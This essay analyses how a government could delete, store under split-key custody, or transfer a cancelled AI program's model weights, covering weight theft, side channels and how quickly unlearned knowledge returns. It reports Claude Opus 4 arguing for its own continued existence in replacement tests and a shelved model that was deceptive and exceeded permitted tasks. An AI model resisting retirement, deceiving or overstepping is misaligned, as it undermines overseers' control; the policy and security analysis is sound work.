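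The device must work alone, because otherwise it could keep the old data and pass the random data to another machine, which would calculate the answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) addresses this by timing the replies. The inspector asks for randomly chosen blocks and accepts only answers that come back too quickly to have come from a distant machine. In a data centre, the other machine could be in the next rack, which would add only a few nanoseconds of delay. Inspectors would probably do better to unplug the cables between machines, or to fill every machine in the building with random data at the same time.

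They would also need to know how much memory each device actually has. The owner of Chandramouli and Hibbard's 1,024-gigabyte drive could declare only 900 gigabytes, pass the test, and keep data on the other 124.

Inspectors would usually find it simpler to watch ordinary drives being melted than to check a proof of erasure. Such proofs are more useful for equipment the owner wants to keep. Neither method reveals copies kept elsewhere.

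### Searching for undeclared copies

Inspectors who suspect that other copies exist can search for them. Suppose staff have hidden 20 copies, and the inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 100 copies, it is about 37%. To have a 99% chance of finding all 100, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

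Real searches would rarely reach 99%, since a copy might be on a portable drive in somebody's attic. The chances of finding each copy would also not be independent. A person with one good hiding place can put every copy there, and inspectors will then probably find all of them or none. If one conspirator confesses, inspectors might find 20 copies in an afternoon.

An honest state can't use a search to prove that it has hidden nothing, but a search can reduce suspicion. Suppose a rival initially sees a 20% chance that the state has kept a copy, and a search would find such a copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 11%. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would lower it to about 6%. Without anything like material accountancy for model weights, more searches could keep lowering the figure but never bring it to zero.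 Whether 6% is acceptable depends on how much damage the rival thinks the model could do.

### Could cryptography supply the proof?

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain the basic obstacle to proving deletion by comparing an encrypted message with a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a safe but no key, Bob can prove that he has given up the contents by handing the safe back. If she gives him an encrypted file, he can send it back and keep a copy, which he can read if he ever gets the key. No message he sends can prove that he kept no copy, because he could have sent the same message after making one. This is true however well the software is engineered.

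Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this to make a message that Bob can provably delete. Alice prepares a series of particles, each carrying one random bit. She encodes some bits one way and the rest another way, so that measuring a particle the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys its bit. She scrambles her message with the bits encoded one way and keeps a record of the others to check the deletion later. Bob receives the scrambled message and the particles, but does not know how each bit was encoded.

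To delete the message, Bob measures every particle in the way that suits the check bits and sends Alice the results. This ruins the bits he would need to unscramble the message. If he tries to save some of those by measuring particles the other way, he will get some check bits wrong and Alice will notice. The proof rests on an uncertainty relation, which says roughly that, for *n* particles,

*uncertainty about the message bits + uncertainty about the check bits ≥ n*

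where both uncertainties are in bits. If Bob's answers leave almost no uncertainty about the check bits, almost all of it has to fall on the message bits.

The guarantee holds only if Alice withholds the key until Bob has sent his results. If he had both the key and the particles, he could read the message and still produce a convincing certificate of deletion. The method is therefore nearly useless for a model that has already been in service, because the operator has to decrypt the weights to run it, and anyone with access can then copy them as ordinary data. Certified deletion might one day help with a custodian who holds an encrypted copy and has never had the key, but it can't help with the laboratory that trained the model.

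The original scheme would also be unwieldy for something as large as a model. According to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026), each key works once and must be at least as long as the message, so a one-terabyte model would need a key of at least eight trillion bits. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) improves on the original scheme with versions that have reusable public keys, and one in which the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. These versions are more practical, but they don't solve the problem of a copy that somebody has already decrypted.

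### Barnett's argument and the case for logs

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem", partly because the files are small and training scatters them widely. He doubts that keeping tamper-proof logs throughout training would be enough, because somebody might extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, without leaving an entry in the log. He adds that the developer itself might do this, and would find it much easier than an outside thief because the hardware is in its own building.

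This seems right as a description of what anyone can prove today, but it is a weaker objection to using logs to reduce doubt. He does not estimate how long it would take to extract a whole frontier model through a side channel. This matters because an attack that needs months of undisturbed access to thousands of chips is much less worrying than one that takes a weekend.

A useful log would record each time software saved a checkpoint and each time anyone read, moved or deleted one. It could record a hash of each checkpoint instead of storing the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, typically 32 bytes, and changing the file changes the hash. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each would take a petabyte, but their hashes would fit in 32 kilobytes and reveal nothing useful about the model.

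Hashes would also help inspectors detect a decoy. A dishonest state could invite them to watch it destroy an older, weaker model while it kept the real one. If the program had recorded a hash of every checkpoint during training, inspectors could check that the file being deleted was the one the training run had produced. They could also keep the list and compare it with any suspicious file found later. A match would be strong evidence that the file was a copy, but the lack of a match would not rule that out, because a compressed or retrained copy would have a different hash.

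A state could still rewrite its log before the inspectors arrived. The program could make this detectable by including in each entry the hash of the previous one and sending the latest hash to its rival every day. Changing an old entry would then change all the later hashes, so they would no longer match the ones the rival had received. Matching hashes would show that nobody altered the log after the program sent them, but not that the log was complete when the staff wrote it.

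Several proposals would have the hardware keep the records, so that their completeness depends less on the staff. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors attached to AI chips that would issue verifiable receipts for what data each chip had processed and how. Together, the receipts would show how a trained model was produced. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that such processors could save snapshots of a chip's memory to compare with the work its owner had declared. They think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, though they say most of the mechanisms they survey would need years of research.

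*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information in or out of the data centre and recording hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic and demand the original data, which would go to a special facility that checks it without revealing its contents to the other side. If that data differed from what had passed through the cable, the hashes would not match. A gateway device would remove hidden signals that hashing misses, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design covers only the tapped cables, so guards would still have to search people for portable drives.

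Limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips would help too. Scher and Thiergart propose this mainly to stop the group from joining a larger training run, but it would also slow theft. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, or about three days if someone had compressed it to a quarter of its size. That would give the monitors some time to notice, although a patient thief could hide the weights inside what look like ordinary answers.

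These schemes are generally vulnerable to disguise. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as an open problem how to confirm where a model is stored in a machine's memory when the operator may be trying to hide it. They expect that rivals could get round most hardware monitoring until substantial further research is done. Their proposals also target activities that use thousands of chips for months, and a stolen model running on one small rack is well below that scale.

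Research on machine unlearning gives another reason for caution. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model that stays in use. It differs from deleting the model, but raises the same question of how an owner can prove that something is gone. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the tests for unlearning and found that a dishonest owner can sometimes keep the data and still pass. It cites one study in which a model passed one unlearning test and failed another.

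Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programs as closer to ready than any of the hardware. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so they are better at detecting large violations than small ones. An undeclared training run needs a team, any of whom might talk, while a single administrator can copy a file and tell nobody. If the state wants to use the copy, the secret becomes harder to keep, because operators, users and maintenance staff have to be involved.

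Logs and taps would therefore narrow the rival's concern from a copy taken by anyone with access, at any time and by any route, to one taken by somebody who beat a particular set of controls during a known period. This is an improvement, but only for a program that installed the controls before it produced any weights worth stealing.

### How much proof is enough?

A government that cancels a disappointing program to save money only needs to show that it has erased every known copy. It can follow the NIST guide, collect certificates from its contractors and test partners, and have an auditor compare them with the list of checkpoints.

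A government that acts alone because it fears the model also has an easier task than one that must convince a rival, since it can examine the logs and weights without exposing them to a foreign power. But its investigators are as likely as anyone to miss a theft that happened before they were appointed.

When a state is proving deletion to a rival, the order of events matters as much as the technology. The state would do best to stop all copying, agree with the inspectors on a list of copies, and check the hashes before destroying anything. The inspectors could then watch staff wipe the keys and melt the drives.

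The state should also claim only that it has destroyed every copy in its records, and provide those records so that inspectors can test the claim. If it declared that no copy exists, which it cannot know, and a former contractor's backup later came to light, the rival would have good reason to treat an honest mistake as a lie.

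## Could the weights be kept in secure storage instead?

A government that can't prove it has deleted every copy of a model could keep one copy under guard and let outsiders check on it. The necessary cryptography is decades old, but no government has publicly stored a frontier model this way. Evidence on how well it might work comes from AI companies that keep old models, research on how thieves might steal weights, and the smallpox virus, which two countries still hold long after the disease was eradicated.

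### Reasons to keep a copy

Training the model again would be expensive. If the program used 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour, the run would have cost $480 million, before counting failed runs, data and salaries. A government that erased the weights and then changed its mind would have to pay for training again, although the cost should fall over time. If methods improve by a factor of three a year, the low end of the range that Barnett collected, an equally capable model would cost about $53 million to train after two years.

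The weights are also the best evidence of what the program built. Test results cover only the questions testers thought to ask, and a court or treaty body may later want to ask different ones. Investigators could also use the original weights to recognise copies that someone had trained further. Such training changes a file's hash but usually leaves most weights close to their earlier values, so an inspector with the original can compare the numbers directly. This comparison would not work for a model trained from scratch on the original's answers.

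Researchers who want to know why a model deceived its users need the model itself, and ideally the checkpoints that would show when the behaviour began. Security agencies might want to use the model to prepare for a rival's. If it is good at breaking into networks, they could have it attack replicas of the country's own systems, then repair the weaknesses it found. How much this helped would depend on how closely the rival's model resembled it. A publicly available model of nearly the same ability might serve the same purpose at less risk.

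A sealed copy is enough if a government keeps the weights only in case it changes its mind, or as evidence that someone may need once in ten years. Research and defence require people to run the model regularly, and each run exposes the decrypted weights to insiders. A government that keeps the weights for research therefore needs a guarded laboratory as well as a vault.

A more speculative reason for storing the weights is that deletion might wrong the model. Nobody knows whether AI models have experiences or interests that matter morally. If they do, deleting a model could be a mistake that a government can't correct, whereas it could still delete a stored model later. This favors caution, though it doesn't show that a model benefits from being stored. If the model could help to kill large numbers of people, even a small chance of theft might outweigh this concern.

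### What AI companies have kept

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public. The promise also covers future models that see significant use within the company, and it lasts at least as long as the company does. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

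Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, researchers lose the chance to study it, and the model might have morally relevant preferences about its replacement, which the company calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety, because Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement in fictional test scenarios. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when testers left it no ethical option. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to resist retirement if the real circumstances give them less to object to. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them.

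The safety reason would apply if a cancelled program's model were still running while officials planned its deletion, but they could avoid most of this risk by switching it off first. The evidence comes from a company's tests of invented situations, so it is a weak guide to how often a model would resist deletion in practice.

Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper. In *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, Anthropic restated its promise to preserve them and said it hopes to make past models public again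 at some point. The Decoder reports that the pledge to keep deployed models' weights also appears in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave.

A model built for a government could fall outside this promise if Anthropic neither released it nor used it much. The promise would also be a poor template for a cancelled program because it lasts only as long as the organisation that made it, so a government would have to give the weights to an institution that will outlive the program.

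OpenAI provides a recent example of how little may change when a developer cancels a model. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks.

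OpenAI did not discard the work. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company planned to investigate the causes of the faults, give the underlying base model more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), and build new GPT-6 models from it. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may or may not share that base.

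OpenAI cancelled a product and never claimed to be giving up the capability. A government that announced the end of its program but kept the base model "for study" would be in much the same technical position, whatever it intended.

### How a vault would work

As with deletion, the program would first stop all copying and list the existing copies. Engineers would choose one copy to keep and check its hash against the training log. They would encrypt that copy with a new key, on a machine that had never been connected to a network, and then destroy every other copy they knew about.

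The custodians would put the encrypted weights on drives in a guarded room with no network or radio connection. Drives fail, so they would want a duplicate and have to move the file to new drives every few years. A thief can do little with the encrypted file alone, so the key needs the most protection, and no single person should hold it.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that, for example, any three of five people can rebuild it while any two learn nothing about it. The method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. Suppose the key is 7. A machine picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

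*f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²*

It gives the five custodians the values of the curve at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, and then erases the curve. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating

*3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7*

Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. Custodians 1 and 2 alone can fit a parabola through their two points for any key, so they cannot tell which key is right. Real systems use a random key of up to 78 digits and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, because ordinary whole numbers would give hints about the key.

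Ten groups of three custodians can open the file. Two custodians can lose their shares without harm, but if three do, nobody can read the file again. The number of shares required is therefore a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of giving up a share to a thief and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
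|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The assumption that the custodians are independent is doubtful. If the head of government can dismiss them and appoint their successors, one person in effect controls all five shares. A democracy might choose a senior judge, an opposition legislator on an oversight committee, the national archivist, the head of the nuclear regulator and the president of the national academy of sciences. They answer to different people and would be hard to replace all at once. Each would need independent technical advice on any request to open the vault.

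The key is most exposed on the machine that creates it and on any machine that later rebuilds it, because each holds the whole key. The custodians should have these machines inspected, keep them inside the vault and destroy their memory after use. After each opening, and whenever a new custodian takes over, they should encrypt the file with a new key, hand out new shares and destroy the old encrypted copies. Otherwise, three people who had kept their old shares could still open an old copy.

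A log would record each visit and each opening, with the names of those present, the stated purpose and anything that left the room. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, as in a training log, and every custodian would receive the latest hash, so that any later rewriting could be detected. Inspectors could calculate the encrypted file's hash without being able to read the file. If it matched the hash from the day the custodians sealed the file, they would know that the file was still there and unaltered, but somebody could still have copied it.

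### Giving a rival part of the key

A rival holding one of the five shares would have very little control, because it could not open the file alone and the other four custodians could open it without the rival's share.

The government could give the rival a veto by splitting the key into two pieces, both needed to open the file. The rival would hold one, and five domestic custodians would share the other under the three-of-five rule. The rival could then block an opening but could not read the file. Losing its piece would have the same effect as erasing that copy. Two states with similar models could each hold a veto over the other's vault, so neither would have to trust the other more than it was trusted in return.

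A veto works badly if the government is keeping the model as a defence against that same rival, because the rival could refuse permission in the crisis the model was kept for. An international body would have less reason to refuse, but it would need rules about when to agree and would have to keep its piece safe for decades. The IAEA lost its own files on South Africa, which suggests that this could be difficult.

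Barnett cites the START treaties as some precedent for intrusive checks between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors under those treaties could count missiles, but a veto over the stored weights covers only the copy in the vault.

### Who might steal the weights

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should usually defeat.

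| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
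| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To protect the weights from the most capable states, RAND recommended completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data could leave, and new hardware that would let people use a model without letting them extract its weights. RAND expected this to take years of further investment.

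Developers still seem some way from reaching the top level for models in active use. In 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave securing weights only a medium grade for readiness. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable systems before it resumed training them, after incidents in which test versions of AI models had reached other organisations' platforms. Those incidents were not thefts, but OpenAI was probably not meeting RAND's standard of isolation while its systems had internet access.

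A vault is easier to defend than a working model because it has no users, no researchers logging in and no network. Most of the remaining risk comes from people. A state prepared to spend $1 billion could try to bribe, threaten or deceive three custodians and some of the guards, and splitting the key only increases the number of people it has to reach. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown et al., 2026) argues that compression also makes stolen weights easier to move, so the guards can't rely on the file's size to slow a thief.

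Secure storage also can't undo thefts that happened before the weights were stored. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government ensure weights are protected before developers build sufficiently capable systems, because a leak could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond.

### The smallpox stocks

Smallpox virus is in one respect a closer precedent than uranium, because anyone with a small sample and a suitable laboratory can make more. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two authorised collections remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is at Koltsovo, in Siberia, where Russia moved it from Moscow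 in 1994.

The WHO's member states planned to destroy both remaining stocks of smallpox virus on 30 June 1999, then put it off, and in 2002 they allowed research to continue without a fixed date for destruction. They postponed the decision again in 2011 and 2014. Supporters of retention argued that scientists needed live virus to develop treatments and vaccines in case someone else had secretly kept some. The research contributed to a drug, tecovirimat, which US regulators approved in 2018. Opponents thought that the essential work was done and that the stocks were now the greater danger.

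Custodians of model weights would probably face similar pressure to postpone destruction. There will usually be another useful experiment to run, and the experts best able to judge its value will often be those who want to run it. Deadlines for destroying the smallpox virus had little force because the United States and Russia held it, wanted to keep it and could not be compelled to destroy it. Splitting the key to the weights among three custodians might help. If each had a legal duty to destroy their share on a set date, the file could become unreadable even if whoever held the drives refused to cooperate.

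The WHO's system has features that could be used for an AI vault. A committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and inspectors visit both sites roughly every two years. But inspectors can only check the stocks they know about. In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox dating from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two vials could still grow. The United States had been wrong about its own holdings for more than 30 years, apparently without intent to deceive, and old backups of a model would be at least as easy to overlook.

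Authorised custody did not guarantee peaceful use either. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who left for the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of smallpox for weapons. If he was right, one of the two authorised holders was running the kind of secret program the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

Weights are in some ways harder to keep secure than a virus, because a decrypted file can be copied with just a cable and a drive, whereas growing smallpox requires specialised equipment and endangers the people doing it.

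### Could the program simply start again?

The main objection to storing the weights is that the program could be restarted quickly. A new government that wanted the model back would need three custodians and a small rack of chips, and could be running it within days. Rebuilding the model without the weights would take far longer. A rival could therefore reasonably regard secure storage as a pause in the program.

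However, if deletion can't be proven, it may leave the program as restartable as storage would, because a state could hide a copy and later use it without telling anybody. Opening the vault, by contrast, would involve several custodians and leave a record, and might need the rival's consent.

This reply leaves out the possibility that a state with a vault also has a hidden copy. Suppose a rival sees a 10% chance of a hidden copy after a declared deletion. Suppose that with a vault this chance stays the same, and there is also an independent 5% chance that somebody misuses or steals the copy inside. The chance of at least one of these problems is then 14.5%, so the rival is worse off. The vault would be no worse than deletion only if it cut the chance of a hidden copy to about 5%.

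Keeping the weights in secure storage might reduce the risk of secret copies. Officials who think they may need the model one day have less reason to hide a copy if a lawful one exists, and staff who believe destroying it is wrong have less reason to smuggle one out. Nobody has measured either effect. A rival might also prefer a somewhat higher chance of a restart it could see coming to a lower chance of a secret one.

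This objection hardly matters to a government that cancelled its program over cost, and keeping the weights is cheap. A government that believes its model could cause a catastrophe should probably destroy every copy it can find, even though it cannot prove that it found them all. The copy in the vault would be dangerous to the government's own citizens as well as to the rival, and the government can at least be sure of destroying that copy.

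## Who could receive the weights, and could they be made less dangerous first?

A government that wants neither to destroy the weights nor to guard them could give them to another agency, a company, an ally, an international body or the public. The choice of recipient matters, but whether the recipient gets the file itself or can only use the model matters more.

If the government keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests over a network, it can refuse requests, keep records of them and cut off access. The recipient would then have only the answers it had already received, although it could train an imitation of the model on them. If the government sends the weights instead, it has to rely on law, contracts and inspections, and it can't enforce any of these against a copy it doesn't know about. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to keep weights within a limited group,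 but would find it extremely difficult to check whether anyone in the group had made another copy.

It might be possible to send the weights locked inside hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on AI chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. They suggest using these to test a rival's model, but a recipient could also use them to run weights it cannot read. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so sending weights this way would be safer if the recipient were a company rather than a foreign government.

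The options compare as follows if the recipient gets an unlocked file.

| Recipient | What it gains | What the sender still controls | Can the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency | The full model for its own work | Budgets, orders and oversight | It can order the file back, but copies may remain |
| A company | A product it did not pay to train | Licence terms and inspections | A court can order deletion but cannot confirm it |
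| An ally | A model it can run and adapt at home | Whatever the ally agreed to | Only if the ally cooperates |
| An international body | A model for research or inspection | A vote or a veto | Only if the other members agree |
| The public | Everything | Nothing | No |

### Another agency, and the program that came back

Giving the weights to another agency is the simplest transfer, because the same secrecy laws apply and the same head of government can reverse it. It also gives the government an easy way to undo the cancellation without announcing it.

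Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research effort at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003) describes a plan to combine new tools for detecting and anticipating terrorist attacks, under an office headed by the retired admiral John Poindexter. The tools would have searched government databases and people's personal records, which provoked a public outcry. In September 2003 Congress removed all of the program's funding and closed the office (Secrecy News, *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On*, 2003).

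Much of the work seems to have continued. Truthdig's *‘Total Information Awareness’ Lives On* quotes a National Journal investigation, based on documents and intelligence sources, which found that officials had moved the research to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency. They renamed key projects but kept funding them, often under the same contracts. According to Schneier on Security's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (2006), the core system that linked the tools became "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks became "Topsail". PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* lists the two contracts at $19 million and $3.7 million.

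Lawmakers directed that the office should end, as PR Watch says of the whole program, but they allowed intelligence agencies to keep using such tools. Their report on the bill said that it did not restrict the foreign intelligence budget from using them against terrorism, and Senator Daniel Inouye said the negotiators had agreed to let that effort continue. The transfer therefore undid the cancellation as the public understood it, though the bill may have allowed it. Senator Ron Wyden later asked intelligence chiefs at a hearing whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to their agencies, in an exchange broadcast by Democracy Now!

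An AI program could survive in the same way if the law closed an office and cut its budget but did not mention the weights. A law meant to end the capability would have to name the weights and their derivatives, forbid every agency (including secret ones) from holding or running them, and assign someone with the right clearances to check. If the government cancelled the program only to save money, transferring the weights to another agency does no harm, and that agency gets a model someone else has paid for.

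### Companies, allies and international bodies

A company could maintain the model and might pay for it. If the government owns the weights, it could use a licence to limit who uses the model and to require inspections. The main worry is theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no AI company in 2024 met even the third of RAND's five security levels. Companies may have improved since then, but a government that moves weights out of a classified facility should expect weaker protection.

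Belfield also has the most detailed proposal for sharing weights among states. He imagines the United States, its allies and leading companies building frontier models together. People in member countries could send requests to a central system. If security was good enough, the partnership could instead send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. This would be faster for users and let each country run the model within its borders.

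He compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors from a new International AI Agency would check that licence holders did not copy the model or give it dangerous capabilities through further training. He would exclude adversaries, especially China, because of the risk of theft.

Belfield designed this for a program that is still running. His licence holders have a reason to comply because they want the next model and the chips to run it. A cancelled program would have less leverage because it has no next model to withhold. The uranium comparison is also imperfect, because reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb, whereas a licence holder who diverted the weights would have the complete model.

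An international body might reassure states that would never trust the sender's allies. But states have been reluctant to give such bodies custody of dangerous things. Belfield mentions President Eisenhower's early idea of an international "bank" for nuclear material. It became the IAEA, which mostly inspects material that states keep. A body that ran the model would also need staff from many countries, and each of them would be a possible route for theft. The risk would be much lower if the body only stored an encrypted copy, but it would then serve only as another vault.

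### Can a model be diluted like uranium?

All of these transfers would be safer if the government could weaken the model first, much as Russia diluted weapons uranium before selling it as fuel. The government could train the model further to remove particular knowledge, train a new model on selected outputs of the old one, or add filters that block dangerous requests.

One form of unlearning removes knowledge through further training. The simplest version adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting texts about, say, dangerous viruses, while ordinary training continues on other subjects. A popular alternative, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal calculations in a random direction whenever it processes text about the unwanted subject. Both methods take little computing power, and the model then does badly in tests on that subject.

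A model can do badly on tests of a subject and still retain knowledge of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean for 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), the formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the other model learned it. Its weights had kept something useful that didn't show in its answers, so an inspector who only questioned a weakened model could easily miss it.

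Lee and colleagues had better results when they applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate it. This is known as distillation. The new model learned the wanted abilities without most of the unwanted ones. In some tests it relearned the unwanted material about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The new models were the same size as the old ones, but a government could train a smaller one, which would probably be less capable in general.

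Because this means training a whole new model, they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

*damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise*

Here α sets how much of the old model to wipe out and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0 nothing changes, and if both are 1 the weights are completely random. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. Larger values of α made the removal more lasting but required more computing for the repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing.

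That much computing would cost roughly $290–380 million for a model whose training run cost $480 million, if results from such small models apply to large ones at all. The program would also need its big cluster, perhaps after the government had promised to stop training. Lee and colleagues tried a much lighter version on an existing model with two billion weights. It made the removal last longer, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

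### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Dangerous knowledge stays out of a model longer if it is filtered from the training data than if it is removed afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, 8–9% of the total. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, while people have typically undone earlier safeguards within several hundred.

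This is a strong result by academic standards, but the attack was small. It used two Nvidia chips for about 17 hours, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and a foreign intelligence service could spend a million times as much. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in the question. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

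Other studies also find that unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU recovered the removed knowledge within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, while a strictly filtered model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, reversing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as reversing a filter that had removed individual medical words from the training data. The gap grew with model size, which counts against relying on unlearning for a frontier model.

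In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added unlearning to the original training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model with about a billion weights had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Tokens needed to reverse it |
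|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 0.10 million |
| Filtered data, then RMU after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtered data, with unlearning during training | 2.09 million |

The last method is 20 times better than filtering alone. Still, two million tokens is only about fifteen long books, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's training text.

Filtering failed here after 0.10 million tokens but survived 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, where the test was different. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, whereas a model may get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style. The models also differed in size, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the most effective training settings for each attack. The rankings within each study are therefore more informative than the token totals.

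A government that already has a finished model would have to train another to use filtering or unlearning during training. Newer methods for treating finished models do not solve the problem either. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget everything outside one approved field, which might suit a model meant only for hospitals. But after the model was trained further on just 400 examples of ordinary instructions, attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. A recipient could accidentally weaken the protection in this way while adapting the model to its own work.

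*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a method that also fails against full retraining, but the owner can reapply its changes afterwards. That is useful to an owner who keeps the weights and lets customers adapt the model through a service. A recipient who holds the weights and wants the knowledge back would not reapply the changes.

Uranium is therefore a poor analogy, because turning reactor fuel into a weapon takes an enrichment plant, while reversing unlearning takes suitable text and a few chips. The text might be hard to get if the program trained its model on secret data, but not if the knowledge came from published papers. These experiments also deal mostly with factual knowledge. Skill at hacking or AI research would probably be harder to remove, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

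### Why filters stay behind

AI companies commonly run separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. These filters can work well when the company controls the computer running the model, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A licence could require the recipient to keep the filters on, though the protection would then depend on the licence and on inspectors checking compliance.

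Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals do travel with the weights, but further training can remove them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more promising arrangement for models that stay on the provider's machines. The provider would run a model trained without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database that only trusted users could search. A government could adapt this by sending out the model and keeping the database. The protection would last only until the recipient found the same information elsewhere.

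### Giving the model to everyone

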